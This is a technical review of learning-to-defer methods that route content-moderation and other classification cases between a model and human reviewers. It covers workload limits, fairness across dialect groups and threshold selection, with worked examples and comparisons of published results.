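That sweep measured accuracy but not workload, and the best λ, 0.05, saved very little human effort. It gave the classifier only about 5% of the voting weight, so committees filled by five draws included the classifier on about a quarter of posts. The chance that all five draws pick the classifier is about 3 in 10 million, so people took part in practically every decision. Per 1,000 posts, the committees used about 4,750 human votes and made about 30 fewer errors than the classifier alone (92% accuracy against 89%), or nearly 160 human votes for each error avoided.

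Committee size limits the number of votes per post, but not the number of posts that people see. The committee can also need to be large. When Keswani and colleagues replaced the simulated reviewers with 170 real crowdworkers, the system needed a committee of about 60 to do as well as the classifier alone. They attribute this to having few past answers from each person, which makes it hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

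### Thresholds set after training

A developer can instead leave the penalty for deferring out of training, which also avoids the harm it can do to the classifier. The trained system gives every post a score, such as the reviewers' estimated accuracy minus the classifier's confidence. To send 20% of posts to people, the developer scores a sample of past posts and sets the threshold so that 20% of them score above it. By moving the threshold, the developer can plot the whole curve of accuracy against workload from a single training run.

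Zhang and colleagues object that this requires having all the test cases before the system can decide any of them. That is true of many published curves, for which researchers sort the test set, but a forum can use last month's posts instead. With 1,000 of those posts and a target of 20%, sampling error would typically move the actual share of posts sent to people by about one percentage point, as long as new posts resemble the old ones.

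Their other objection is more serious. They trained their own system on images of colon tissue, once for a coverage of 20% and once for 60%, and then moved each system's threshold over the full range. The two curves were quite different. Moving the threshold far from the share it was trained for gives a jointly trained classifier a mix of cases it isn't suited to. Moving a threshold is safest with a classifier that would be much the same whatever share of cases went to people, such as a staged one.

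Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, train no deferrer. They use *conformal prediction*, which turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The developer chooses a fraction, called the miscoverage rate, and finds a cutoff that the true label meets on all but that fraction of 1,000 labelled examples. For a new case, the set contains every label that meets the cutoff. On average, it misses the true label no more often than the chosen rate.

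If the set contains one label, the system uses the classifier's answer. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those particular labels apart. Lowering the miscoverage rate enlarges the sets and sends more cases to people. The system behaves like the best expert as the rate approaches zero and like the classifier as it approaches one. On both test datasets, a range of rates in between gave higher accuracy than either the best expert or the classifier alone.

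With one scoring rule, however, the human share falls at first as the miscoverage rate rises, and then goes up again. This rule admits every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. At high miscoverage rates, the threshold is so high that ambiguous images have no label above it, and the method sends those images to the most accurate expert.

The table compares the method with a pre-trained version of Verma and colleagues' multi-expert system, using the same network design. The skin-lesion experts were simulated.

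| Task | Method | System accuracy | Human share | Labels per expert | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10H | Conformal | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 | 12 s |
| CIFAR10H | Trained deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 | 1,729 s |
| Skin lesions | Conformal | 89.6% | 39% | 840 | 4 s |
| Skin lesions | Trained deferral | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 | 788 s |

Bary and colleagues' system saves many expert labels. On CIFAR10H, they estimate that the pre-trained system would need between 11,000 and 18,000 labels per expert to beat theirs reliably. The workload results are mixed. On skin lesions, the trained system was almost as accurate with less than half the human work, but this was partly because its classifier had an extra 50 epochs of training. The researchers chose the miscoverage rate for accuracy and didn't compare the methods at equal workloads.

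The method helps less on a forum with only two labels. With the fixed-level rule, a post has two plausible labels, or none, exactly when the classifier's confidence is below some value. Deferral then follows Chow's rule again, which would send post B to the reviewers before post A. The error rate on the posts that the classifier keeps can also differ from the miscoverage rate. If the miscoverage rate is 5% and the classifier keeps half of the posts, all of the misses could fall on that half, and the classifier would be wrong on 10% of it.

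### Limits built into training

A developer can put the limit into the training objective so that the classifier suits its actual share of the work, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024. In their method, the deferrer assigns probabilities for each image to the classifier alone, to each expert alone, and to each combination of the classifier and one expert. Training minimises the average loss over these options while requiring the classifier-alone probability to average at least the target coverage.

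A penalty enforces the target. It equals the squared shortfall times a factor that rises throughout training. If the target is 50% and the current average is 30%, the penalty is 0.04 times the factor. The penalty is zero when the average is 50% or higher, whereas a deferral cost would keep discouraging deferral. Zhang and colleagues expect that without the constraint, the deferrer would almost never choose the classifier alone, since people are usually more accurate.

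The constraint applies to average probabilities, but the final system picks the most probable option. If the classifier had a probability of 0.45 on every post and one reviewer had 0.55, the average would be 45% but the actual coverage would be zero. The training loss favours probabilities near 0 or 1, which should keep this gap small, but a forum should still check the coverage of the final decisions.

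On seven image tasks, the method had the largest area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the accuracy averaged over all possible shares of cases sent to people. On the bone images, it scored 85.3, against 82.5 for the best competing method. Some of the improvement probably comes from combining human and model answers, which most of the competing methods can't do. The average includes many shares that a particular forum would never use.

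### FALCON and tired reviewers

Limiting how many cases go to people may be necessary for accuracy as well as for staffing, because people make more mistakes as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FALCON that accounts for this effect. It handles cases in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Before each decision, the deferrer receives the image and the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session.

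The experts are simulated. Their accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of the published settings and a session of 100 cases, an expert starts at 90% accuracy, peaks near 100% after five cases, and drops to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60. Accuracy does not recover until the next session.

FALCON uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer and lower and upper limits on the expert's workload. Each limit has its own penalty factor. The upper factor grows while the system defers too often, which discourages deferral, and the lower factor grows while it defers too rarely, which encourages it. To get a coverage of about 40%, the researchers set the limits on the human share at 55% and 65%.

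The competing methods used the 2024 penalty to control coverage. FALCON had the largest area under the curve on all four datasets:

| Dataset | FALCON | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Emotions in photos | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Bone images | 86.1 | 84.6 |

On CIFAR-100, FALCON's lead was larger with experts who tired quickly. It scored 71.7 against the other system's 67.5 when neither had trained on that fatigue pattern. The researchers also replaced the simulated fatigue curve with a published one for radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again came first, although the individual answers were still simulated.

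These gains may not come from timing the deferrals well. In the simulation, an expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases the expert has already handled. For a given number of deferrals in a session, the expected number of correct human answers is therefore the same regardless of which images are deferred or when. At equal coverage, FALCON's advantage must come from leaving the classifier with images it gets right, from a steadier workload across sessions, or from differences between the classifiers. Real reviewers probably tire faster on hard posts, and the researchers list this as future work.

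In the experiments, fatigue changed the best share of cases to send to people. When experts stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, combining them with the classifier was no better than using just one of them. When experts tired at a normal or rapid rate, the combination beat either alone. A forum with tired reviewers might therefore gain accuracy by sending them fewer posts, even if their time were free.

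### Holding a limit while the system runs

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, enforce capacity limits when the system is in use, rather than during training. Each person or model has a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best policy subtracts a constant from each person's or model's expected accuracy on a case and picks whichever has the highest result. This constant, called a *shadow price*, is the accuracy the system could gain from a little more of that person's or model's capacity. Every limit therefore has a matching shadow price. In the worked example, a human share of one half corresponds to a price of 0.10, and the policy chooses at random on the medium posts.

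The developer doesn't have to know the penalty in advance. The system keeps a tally for each person or model, adding one whenever it assigns them a case and subtracting their target share at every step, but never going below zero. The penalty is this tally multiplied by a constant η, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose that reviewers should get 20% of posts and both tallies start at zero. After one deferral, the reviewers' tally is 0.8 and the classifier's is 0, so a reviewer must be better by 0.40 to get the next post. If the classifier keeps that post, the required advantage falls to 0.20, and if it keeps another, to zero. If the classifier keeps a third post, the system favours the reviewers.

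The tallies stay close to their targets. With two participants and η = 0.5, the final share is guaranteed to be within 8/T of its target after T cases, or 0.4 percentage points after 2,000. In a simulation with a known best price of 0.481, the method settled at about 0.471. But the price still jumps after every decision, so some cases go to the wrong participant just to keep the tally balanced. A smaller η gave lower error but looser control over the shares, and at η = 5 the assignments were little better than random. Deciding 100 cases at a time also lowered the error somewhat, but delayed decisions.

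Across eight datasets, the method's error rate was 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points lower than that of random assignment with the same shares of cases. Random assignment is an easy baseline to beat. Only one dataset, which used noisy photos, paired the classifier with a real person, and there the reduction was 1.3 to 4.2 points. The method also needs the true label after every decision, and forums rarely get one for posts that the classifier decides itself.

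The targets in this method are exact shares, not upper limits. If the forum in the worked example set a human share of 80%, some easy posts would go to reviewers, who are worse at them than the model, and accuracy would drop from 91.7% to 91.0%. If 80% were an upper limit, the best policy would send only 67% of posts to reviewers.

### When the mix of posts changes

A cost is easy to justify when the forum can put a price on errors. If a review costs $0.60 in wages and a wrong decision does $4 of harm, $c$ is 0.15. But many harms have no obvious price, and Franc and colleagues note that a cost is hard to define when errors and rejections are measured in different units. To set a limit, the forum needs only a staffing plan, but it may not have hired the right number of reviewers. The shadow price can help it judge this. If one more review would add 0.10 correct answers and the wages for it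 are equivalent to the harm from 0.02 errors, the forum should hire more people.

Costs and limits also behave differently when the posts change. In the worked example, a cost of 0.15 and a limit of one third lead to identical decisions. Now suppose a controversy makes half of all posts hard, with a quarter easy and a quarter medium:

| Control | Human share before | Accuracy before | Human share after | Accuracy after |
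|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.15 | 33% | 88.3% | 50% | 88.8% |
| Limit of one third | 33% | 88.3% | 33% | 83.8% |

Using a deferral cost keeps each decision correct given that cost, but increases the reviewers' workload by half. Limiting the number of deferrals prevents that increase but lowers accuracy by nearly five points. The deferral cost is the better choice if the forum can bring in extra reviewers; otherwise, the posts would pile up.

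A threshold set after training behaves like a cost here because it sends every hard post to the reviewers, however many there are, even if the developer chose it to meet a limit. A limit learned in training has a similar weakness, since it holds on average for the training data. FALCON's deferrer does receive the running workload, but the researchers didn't test it on a changed mix of cases. To hold a limit through such a change, the system has to keep adjusting, as it does with the tallies, or the developer has to reset the threshold regularly. Even then, a limit on the share of posts sent to people doesn't limit the number of reviews. If traffic doubles from 1,000 posts a day to 2,000, a human share of 20% means 400 reviews instead of 200.

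A penalty that rises with the backlog deals with both problems. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add a fixed penalty per deferral plus a waiting penalty for every case in the experts' queue at each time step. The best policy then defers a case when the classifier's expected error is larger than the fixed penalty plus the extra waiting penalty the case will cause.

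Suppose that each step of waiting counts as 0.01 errors, and that the reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing a post in each step. If no other posts arrive, adding a post raises the expected waiting penalty by 0.02 when the queue is empty and by 0.20 when nine posts are already waiting. With a fixed penalty of 0.05, the totals are 0.07 and 0.25. Reviewers who are always right, as Saketos and colleagues assume, would get a medium post when the queue is empty but not when nine posts are waiting.

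In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions and a small language model, tracking the queue made no difference when the experts could clear every deferred question before the next one came in. When the experts were slower, a backlog built up under the policy that ignored the queue, and tracking the queue became essential to keeping costs low.

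## Weights across groups of people and across experts

A system can get more accurate overall while getting worse for one group of users. For example, a forum might gain several points of accuracy by sending more posts to its reviewers, even if they often misread posts in a minority dialect. Developers can counter this by weighting the loss by group. The division of cases among experts also matters, because only one or two reviewers may read the dialect well, and the deferrer can easily fail to send them those posts.

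### Three ways to add up the groups

Suppose 80% of a forum's posts are in the main dialect, 20% are in a minority dialect, and the deferrer can't distinguish the two. It then has to send every post to the same place: the classifier, a general team of reviewers, or a mixed team that includes some speakers of the minority dialect.

| Who answers | Error, main dialect | Error, minority dialect | Average over posts | Average of the two groups | Worse group |
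|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.15 |
| General team | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| Mixed team | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.18 |

The general team does better on the ordinary average. It cuts the overall error by a third compared with the classifier, but doubles the error on the minority dialect.

Keswani and colleagues propose two alternatives. Let $\mathcal L_z$ be their usual weighted sum of classifier loss and deferrer loss, averaged only over posts from group $z$. The three objectives are then

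$$\min\sum_z P(z)\,\mathcal L_z,\qquad \min\sum_z \mathcal L_z,\qquad \min\max_z \mathcal L_z .$$

The first is the ordinary objective. The second, the *balanced* objective, gives each group the same total weight, so here a minority-dialect post counts four times as much as any other post. The third, the *minimax* objective, counts only the group with the highest loss. If we use error rates as losses, the mixed team is better under the balanced objective and the classifier is better under the minimax objective. The classifier's error rate is 3 points lower than the mixed team's on the minority dialect and 5 points higher on the main one.

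A deferrer that could recognise the dialect would avoid this conflict by sending main-dialect posts to the general team and leaving the rest to the classifier. The errors would be 0.05 and 0.15 respectively, and no row of the table does better on any of the three measures. More generally, if the group can be identified from the text and the models can represent any function, one solution minimises every group's loss and is therefore optimal under all three objectives. Group weights therefore matter when the network is small, data are scarce, training is short or the group can't be identified from the text.

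Both alternatives need group labels only during training. This helps a forum that can't record its users' backgrounds for legal or privacy reasons.

### The guarantee on disparity

For two groups, Keswani and colleagues prove that the gap $|\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L_1|$ is no larger at the minimax solution than at the ordinary one. By definition, the minimax solution doesn't raise the highest group loss. The ordinary solution has the lowest average loss, so if the worse-off group's loss falls, the other group's can't also fall. The gap may therefore narrow partly because the better-off group does worse.

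The theorem is about loss, and a smaller gap in loss doesn't imply a smaller gap in error rate. Suppose a system is right on 90% of posts in one group, with a confidence of 0.9, and on 80% in the other, with a confidence of 0.8. The log-losses are 0.33 and 0.50. If the system's confidence on the first group drops to 0.7, that group's loss rises to 0.44 and the gap shrinks by two thirds, although no decision has changed.

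The proof also misses a case in which the minimax objective widens the gap between groups. Suppose 90% of posts come from group 0 and training can reach only two systems. The first has a loss of 0.5 on group 0 and 1.0 on the other group, and the second has losses of 0.9 and 0. The ordinary objective is lower for the first system and the minimax objective is lower for the second, so switching to minimax widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.9. Joint convexity would rule this out, but the weighted sum isn't jointly convex.

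### Twenty simulated reviewers

Keswani and colleagues tested both alternatives on the task of deciding whether each of about 25,000 Twitter posts was offensive. A language model classified 36% of the posts as African-American English (AAE). Of the 20 simulated experts, 15 were less accurate on AAE posts and 5 on the others. Each expert's accuracy was a random number between 60% and 100% on their stronger dialect, and between 60% and that number on their weaker one. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with new experts.

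| System | All posts | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Random committee of five | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Random committee suited to the dialect | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| LL, one reliability score per expert | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Joint training, ordinary | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Joint training, balanced | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Joint training, minimax | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

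The minimax version was the most accurate overall and nearly closed the gap between dialects. It did about as well with committees of five as with the full vote. The balanced version's advantage over ordinary joint training was about as large as the standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

In this table, the majority group gained most, because the classifier did worse on posts that weren't in AAE. But elsewhere the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 84% on AAE posts and 91% on the others, so it is unclear which group's posts the classifier did worse on to begin with.

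The simulation also made voting unusually effective. If the experts' mistakes are independent, as the design implies, a plain majority vote of all 20 would be right on about 99% of posts without any training. An accuracy of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how well the deferrer had learned what each expert was good at.

### 170 crowdworkers

For a test with real people, Keswani and colleagues paid 170 crowdworkers to judge 1,471 of the posts, chosen to balance the two dialects and the original label categories. Each post got about ten answers. They treated the original dataset's labels as the truth and used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the posts and testing on a different fifth each time.

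| System | All posts | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Joint training, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Joint training, balanced | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Joint training, minimax | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Joint training removed about a third of the classifier's errors, whereas the minimax version removed about four fifths in the simulation. The group weights did not improve the results here. A simple majority vote among the workers who judged each post was right 87% of the time, slightly more often than any trained system.

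The gains are smaller partly because real people tend to make the same mistakes. The average worker was right on 77% of posts. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of ten such workers would be right about 96% of the time, far above the observed 87%. Some posts are hard for everyone, and some of the original labels may be wrong.

The deferrer also had only 50 to 100 judged posts from each worker to learn from, although individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%.

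The group weights may have had little bias to correct. Of the 170 workers, 92 did better on non-AAE posts, by 8.5 points on average, and 75 did better on AAE posts, by 7.1 points. A worker who is equally good at both dialects and judges about 43 posts in each would show a gap of about 7 points by chance. Much of the apparent bias could therefore be sampling noise, which no weighting scheme can use.

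### A fair expert and a wider gap

Accuracy by group can hide the errors that matter most to users. If most posts in a dialect are labeled "offensive", a classifier that flags nearly all of them is accurate on average but wrongly flags many acceptable posts. In their tweet experiment with three simulated experts, Mozannar and Sontag therefore measured the difference between dialects in the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the system flags.

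| Expert | Gap, expert alone | Gap, classifier alone | Gap, confidence baseline | Gap, joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both dialects | 0.03 | 0.226 | 0.449 | 0.29 |
| Less accurate on AAE | 0.07 | 0.226 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Less accurate on other posts | 0.08 | 0.226 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

With the fair expert, the confidence baseline raised accuracy from 88% to 93% but doubled the gap. The expert who was worse on non-AAE posts reduced the gap. So a forum can't judge the whole system's fairness by checking the classifier and the reviewers separately.

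A fair expert can widen the gap in wrongful flagging between dialects if the classifier's confidence differs between them. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 46% of acceptable AAE posts and 24% of the others, a gap of 0.22. It is confident about its mistakes on AAE posts, so it never defers them, but it is unsure about its mistakes on the other posts and defers them to an expert who corrects nine in ten. The gap then grows to about 0.44, although the expert treats both dialects alike and neither group's posts are wrongly flagged more often than before. Mozannar and Sontag report only the gaps, not the underlying rates, so this may not be what happened in their experiment.

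Neither group-weighted objective directly targets false positives. Moderators who worry about wrongful removals could treat the acceptable posts in each dialect as a separate group, since both objectives allow any number of groups. Standard tests do little to help check the result, at least in medicine. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging ignore deferral and workload.

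### Spreading the load

If one reviewer is somewhat better than the rest on everything, the deferrer may learn to favour that reviewer on every post. Keswani and colleagues counter this with dropout, randomly ignoring experts' votes during training. An expert whose vote is ignored on an example keeps the same voting weight for that example.

This gives the other experts larger updates. Suppose two reviewers with voting weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correctly flag an offensive post, and the classifier outputs 0. The score is 1 and the combined prediction is 0.73, so little error remains. Without the first reviewer's vote, the prediction drops to 0.35, and the update to the second reviewer's weight is 2.4 times as large.

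In the simulation, a dropout rate of 0.2 spread the load without lowering accuracy, while the LL method sent every post to the same five experts. At much higher dropout rates accuracy fell, presumably because the deferrer could no longer identify the accurate experts. But dropout doesn't limit any expert's workload, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of experts could still end up with most of the cases.

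### Experts who are rarely the best choice

A deferrer can also ignore a specialist who is the best choice on only a few cases. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, address this for staged training, where the deferrer chooses among fixed experts. Write $g_k(x)$ for the deferrer's score for expert $k$, and $v_k$ for the summed costs of all the other experts on that example. Their loss is

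$$\sum_k v_k\,\log\sum_j\exp\!\Big(\frac{g_j(x)-g_k(x)}{\mu_k}\Big),$$

where each expert has a separate margin $\mu_k$ ($\rho_k$ in the paper). Their theory suggests making the margin roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of cases on which that expert is the best choice. For a generalist with 90% of the cases and a specialist with 10%, the generalist's margin is then about 2.1 times the specialist's.

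Suppose the specialist's score is one point too low on a case that should go to the specialist. Reducing the specialist's margin from 1 to 0.48 raises that term of the loss from 1.31 to 2.20 and makes its gradient 2.5 times as large. The deferrer therefore learns faster from the few cases where the specialist is needed.

The margins can also change which decision is best under the loss. With two experts and no fees, ideal training picks the generalist only if the specialist's error rate is more than 2.1 times the generalist's. If the specialist's error rate is 15% and the generalist's is 10%, the case goes to the specialist, even though the generalist makes fewer errors. Unequal margins therefore act partly like a fee on the generalist. This example contradicts a consistency theorem stated by Cortes and colleagues, which covers unequal margins.

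In the experiments, the help with learning outweighed this bias. One test on CIFAR-10 used a network trained mostly on nine of the ten classes and a specialist trained mostly on the tenth. The standard method sent only 2.1% of images to the specialist and had an error rate of 8.1%. With the new margins, the specialist got 9.5% of images and the error rate fell to 1.3%.

The benefit was less clear when the experts were three language models of different sizes answering exam questions. The standard method sent 99.6% of questions to the largest model, although a smaller one was the better choice for 17.8% of them. The new method sent 83.3% to the largest model, close to the ideal share, but the error rate fell only from 43.8% to 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. None of the experts in these tests were people.

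### When the reviewers also supply the labels

Everything so far assumes that the forum knows the true labels of its training posts. A forum with a new policy may have none and ask its reviewers to supply them. Keswani and colleagues (2022) call this a *closed pipeline*, because the people who handle deferred cases also label the training data.

Suppose 75% of the reviewers are always right on the main dialect and guess on the minority dialect, while the other 25% do the reverse. If the system picks one reviewer at random for each post, it is right on 87.5% of main-dialect posts (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) and 62.5% of minority-dialect posts (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5).

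Training on the resulting labels doesn't close this gap. The system treats the chosen reviewer's answer as the truth, so the reviewer gains weight whether the answer was right or wrong. On a minority-dialect post, the system picks a competent reviewer a quarter of the time, and accuracy on that dialect rises by about 0.375 times the size of the reward. The rest of the time it picks a guesser, and accuracy falls by about 0.125 times the reward. The two effects cancel exactly on average. Individual runs can still drift, because a reviewer who gains weight is picked more often and so gains still more.

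This result depends on asking one reviewer at a time. A majority vote of 20 such reviewers would be right on about 89% of minority-dialect posts, because their guesses partly cancel out. Voting doesn't help when most reviewers share the same wrong belief about a dialect.

The proposed remedy is to set the deferrer's initial weights using information about which reviewers suit which posts. The forum could get this information by asking reviewers which dialects they write in, or by testing them on a few posts with known labels. In the example, if unsuited reviewers start with a tenth of the weight of suited ones, the starting accuracies are 98.4% and 88.5%, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10.

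Training can then correct some of the mistakes in this information, but not all. Keswani and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reviewer's low starting weight will increase on average, provided that accurate reviewers together hold more than half of the weight and this reviewer's share isn't too small. With 40 reviewers and committees of five, the minimum share is about 1.3%, so the proof doesn't cover a good reviewer who starts at zero.

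On the artificial task with two clusters, even weak prior information was enough for this method to reach 92% accuracy. The suited expert started with a score of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. With equal starting scores, accuracy was only 60%.

The gains were smaller in a moderation test with 40 simulated experts, 30 of them familiar with standard English and 10 with African American English (AAE). Each expert was 30 points less accurate on the unfamiliar dialect. The forum's prior information identified only two suitable experts per dialect.

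| System | All posts | Worse-off dialect | Other dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random committee of five | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Prior sets the starting point only | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Prior fades out gradually | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The paper calls standard English the worse-off dialect, but three quarters of the experts were better at standard English, so the labels are probably swapped. Training with no prior information reached about 70% on the worse-off dialect. Knowing two experts per dialect added only about 2 points, less than the variation between runs. The gap between dialects narrowed further as the prior identified more experts, especially when the prior set only the starting point.

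A forum with a closed pipeline also can't see the gap in its own records. If its reviewers misjudge a dialect and the system learns to copy them, the system will look accurate on that dialect. To detect the gap, the forum needs posts labelled by people who know the dialect and aren't among the biased reviewers. With 200 such posts per dialect, it could estimate the system's accuracy on each with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the example.

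## Choosing the weights for a given use

Keswani and colleagues say that the choice of α₁ and α₂ depends on context, but say little about what that context includes beyond the difficulty of the task. In practice, the choice depends on when experts are available, how capable the classifier is, how much the developer knows about the experts, and what errors and reviews cost. A developer can find out most of this before training.

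### What to find out first

The experts' availability matters because a classifier that has adapted to them does badly without them. In the swear-word example, joint training is 12 points more accurate than staged training when reviewers are on duty, but 20 points less accurate when they are away. If posts arrive evenly around the clock, staged training is more accurate overall when the reviewers are away more than nine hours a day (37.5% of the time). The forum could also train both classifiers and switch to the staged one when the reviewers leave for the night.

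A classifier with enough capacity to fit every case gains little from adapting to experts, as the capacity theorem suggests, so the ratio of the loss weights matters less. Sometimes the developer can't change the classifier. Medical models, for example, can be large or proprietary, which makes updating them expensive or forbidden (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*). The developer can then train only the deferrer, and α₁ has no role.

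The number of recorded expert decisions limits how finely the deferrer can distinguish between experts. Suppose a clinic and a forum each have 2,000 recorded decisions, and one kind of case makes up a tenth of them. The clinic's decisions all come from one specialist, who has therefore made 200 on that kind of case. If the specialist is right 90% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2 points. The forum's decisions come from 40 reviewers, which leaves 5 per reviewer on such cases and, at the same accuracy, a standard error of 13 points. Keswani and colleagues say it isn't clear how many past decisions are enough, but 5 is clearly too few, so the forum would do better to treat its reviewers as a few groups.

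### A selection procedure

The price of errors and the number of cases people can take determine the deferral cost $c$ or the human share. The developer should fix one of these before comparing loss weights, and can then proceed as follows:

1. Set α₁ to 1 and train a system for each of several values of α₂, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, using several random seeds. Train a staged system for comparison.
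2. On one set of held-out cases, set each system's deferral threshold to give the chosen human share.
3. On a second held-out set, compare system accuracy at that share, and record the classifier's accuracy on all cases.
4. Measure the chosen system once more on cases that played no part in the choice.

These invented results for three values of α₂ show why the human share has to come first:

| α₂ (α₁ = 1) | Human share, default threshold | System accuracy, default threshold | System accuracy, 20% human share | Classifier accuracy, all posts |
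|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 88% |
| 1 | 25% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 87% |
| 3 | 60% | 94.0% | 90.6% | 79% |

With default thresholds, α₂ = 3 gives the highest system accuracy, mostly because it sends the most posts to reviewers. It sends 350 more per 1,000 than α₂ = 1 and makes 11 fewer errors, which is about 32 extra reviews for each error avoided. If reviewers can read only 200 posts per 1,000, α₂ = 3 is the worst of the three settings.

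A forum with a deferral cost $c$ instead of a fixed human share would set each threshold for that cost, then compare the error rate plus $c$ times the human share. Even with the default thresholds, α₂ = 1 has the lowest total at $c = 0.05$, with 0.084 compared to 0.090 for α₂ = 3 and 0.098 for α₂ = 0.3.

The half-point lead of α₂ = 1 over α₂ = 0.3 at equal human share could be noise. With 2,000 held-out posts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points if exactly one of the two systems is right on 4% of posts. The last column is a reason to choose α₂ = 0.3 if the classifier might ever have to work alone.

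Trying many settings adds another error. If ten settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of half a point, the one with the highest measured accuracy will appear about 0.8 points better than it is, which is why the final measurement is needed. Bary and colleagues choose their miscoverage rate and scoring rule on a separate set of cases with expert answers. They note that a larger set makes the choice more reliable but costs more to label.

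*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that pass difficult cases to a black-box model. For each limit on deferral, it picks the settings with the best validation accuracy among those that stay within the limit. Measuring the deferral rate on the training set instead of the test set produced a nearly indistinguishable curve of accuracy against deferral. The training-set rate may be less reliable for a neural network that has memorised the training labels, because the network will be overconfident on those examples. A forum should therefore measure the human share on held-out posts.

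### When errors have different prices

System accuracy counts every error equally, which is wrong for many uses. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a fixed classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In its main scenario, which uses illustrative weights, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as 3.

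If the reviewer is always right, deferring a day adds a loss of 1, while keeping it adds an expected loss equal to the chance of an error times the weight on that error. The policy should therefore defer a day that the classifier labels safe if the chance of an error is above 1/100, and a day it labels warm only if the chance is above 1/3, so the two labels need different confidence thresholds.

Yu and colleagues compared several policies on 1,208 days:

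| Policy | Cost per day | Days reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's confidence | 0.416 | 31% |
| Separate model of the classifier's errors | 0.567 | 44% |
| No review, but a lower bar for predicting a warm day | 0.596 | 0% |
| Review every day | 1.000 | 100% |

The separate error model ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did but led to higher costs, so a developer who chose between them by how well they ranked errors would have picked the worse option. The error model had to recognise risks of around 1% after training on 1,195 days with only about 98 errors.

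They also adapted Mozannar and Sontag's loss and the one-vs-all loss. For Mozannar and Sontag's loss, they chose the value of ρ from 0, 0.5 and 1 that gave the lowest cost on calibration data. The two systems cost 1.05 and 1.31 per day, more than reviewing every day. This is weak evidence against joint training, because the label outputs were fixed and the weights could affect only the deferrer.

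Weighting misses heavily also changes how accurate the reviewer has to be. The error model's policy defers many days on which the classifier is very probably right, and the classifier is about 93% accurate on the deferred days. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore lowers system accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3% in the simulation, while one who is right 95% of the time raises it to 93.6%. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, including the reviewer's accuracy in the deferral rule cut the daily cost from 1.99 to 1.56, which was still worse than no review. A forum should estimate its reviewers' accuracy on the posts it would send them.

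A developer who can't say exactly how serious each error is can repeat the comparison over a plausible range of values. In the river study, errors and reviews together totaled slightly more for deferral with the error model than for the unaided classifier when a miss counted as 5 reviews, and 19% less when it counted as 10.

### When the budget comes first

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the best pair of thresholds under a given limit on human reviews. A fixed classifier gives each case a probability of being positive. The system rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to people. They tried 900 pairs on simulated sets of 10,000 cases, repeating each 100 times, and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both performance and workload.

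They measured performance by F1, which is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For a classifier with equal numbers of confident positive and negative scores, a review budget of 20% gave a best F1 of about 0.93. The score distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review. Larger budgets brought diminishing gains in F1.

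The choice of measure also affects which cases people should review. For accuracy, the best cases to review are those with probabilities closest to ½. For F1, the best cutoff without review is half the F1 achieved. This cutoff is at most ½, so the cases most worth reviewing need not be centred on ½.

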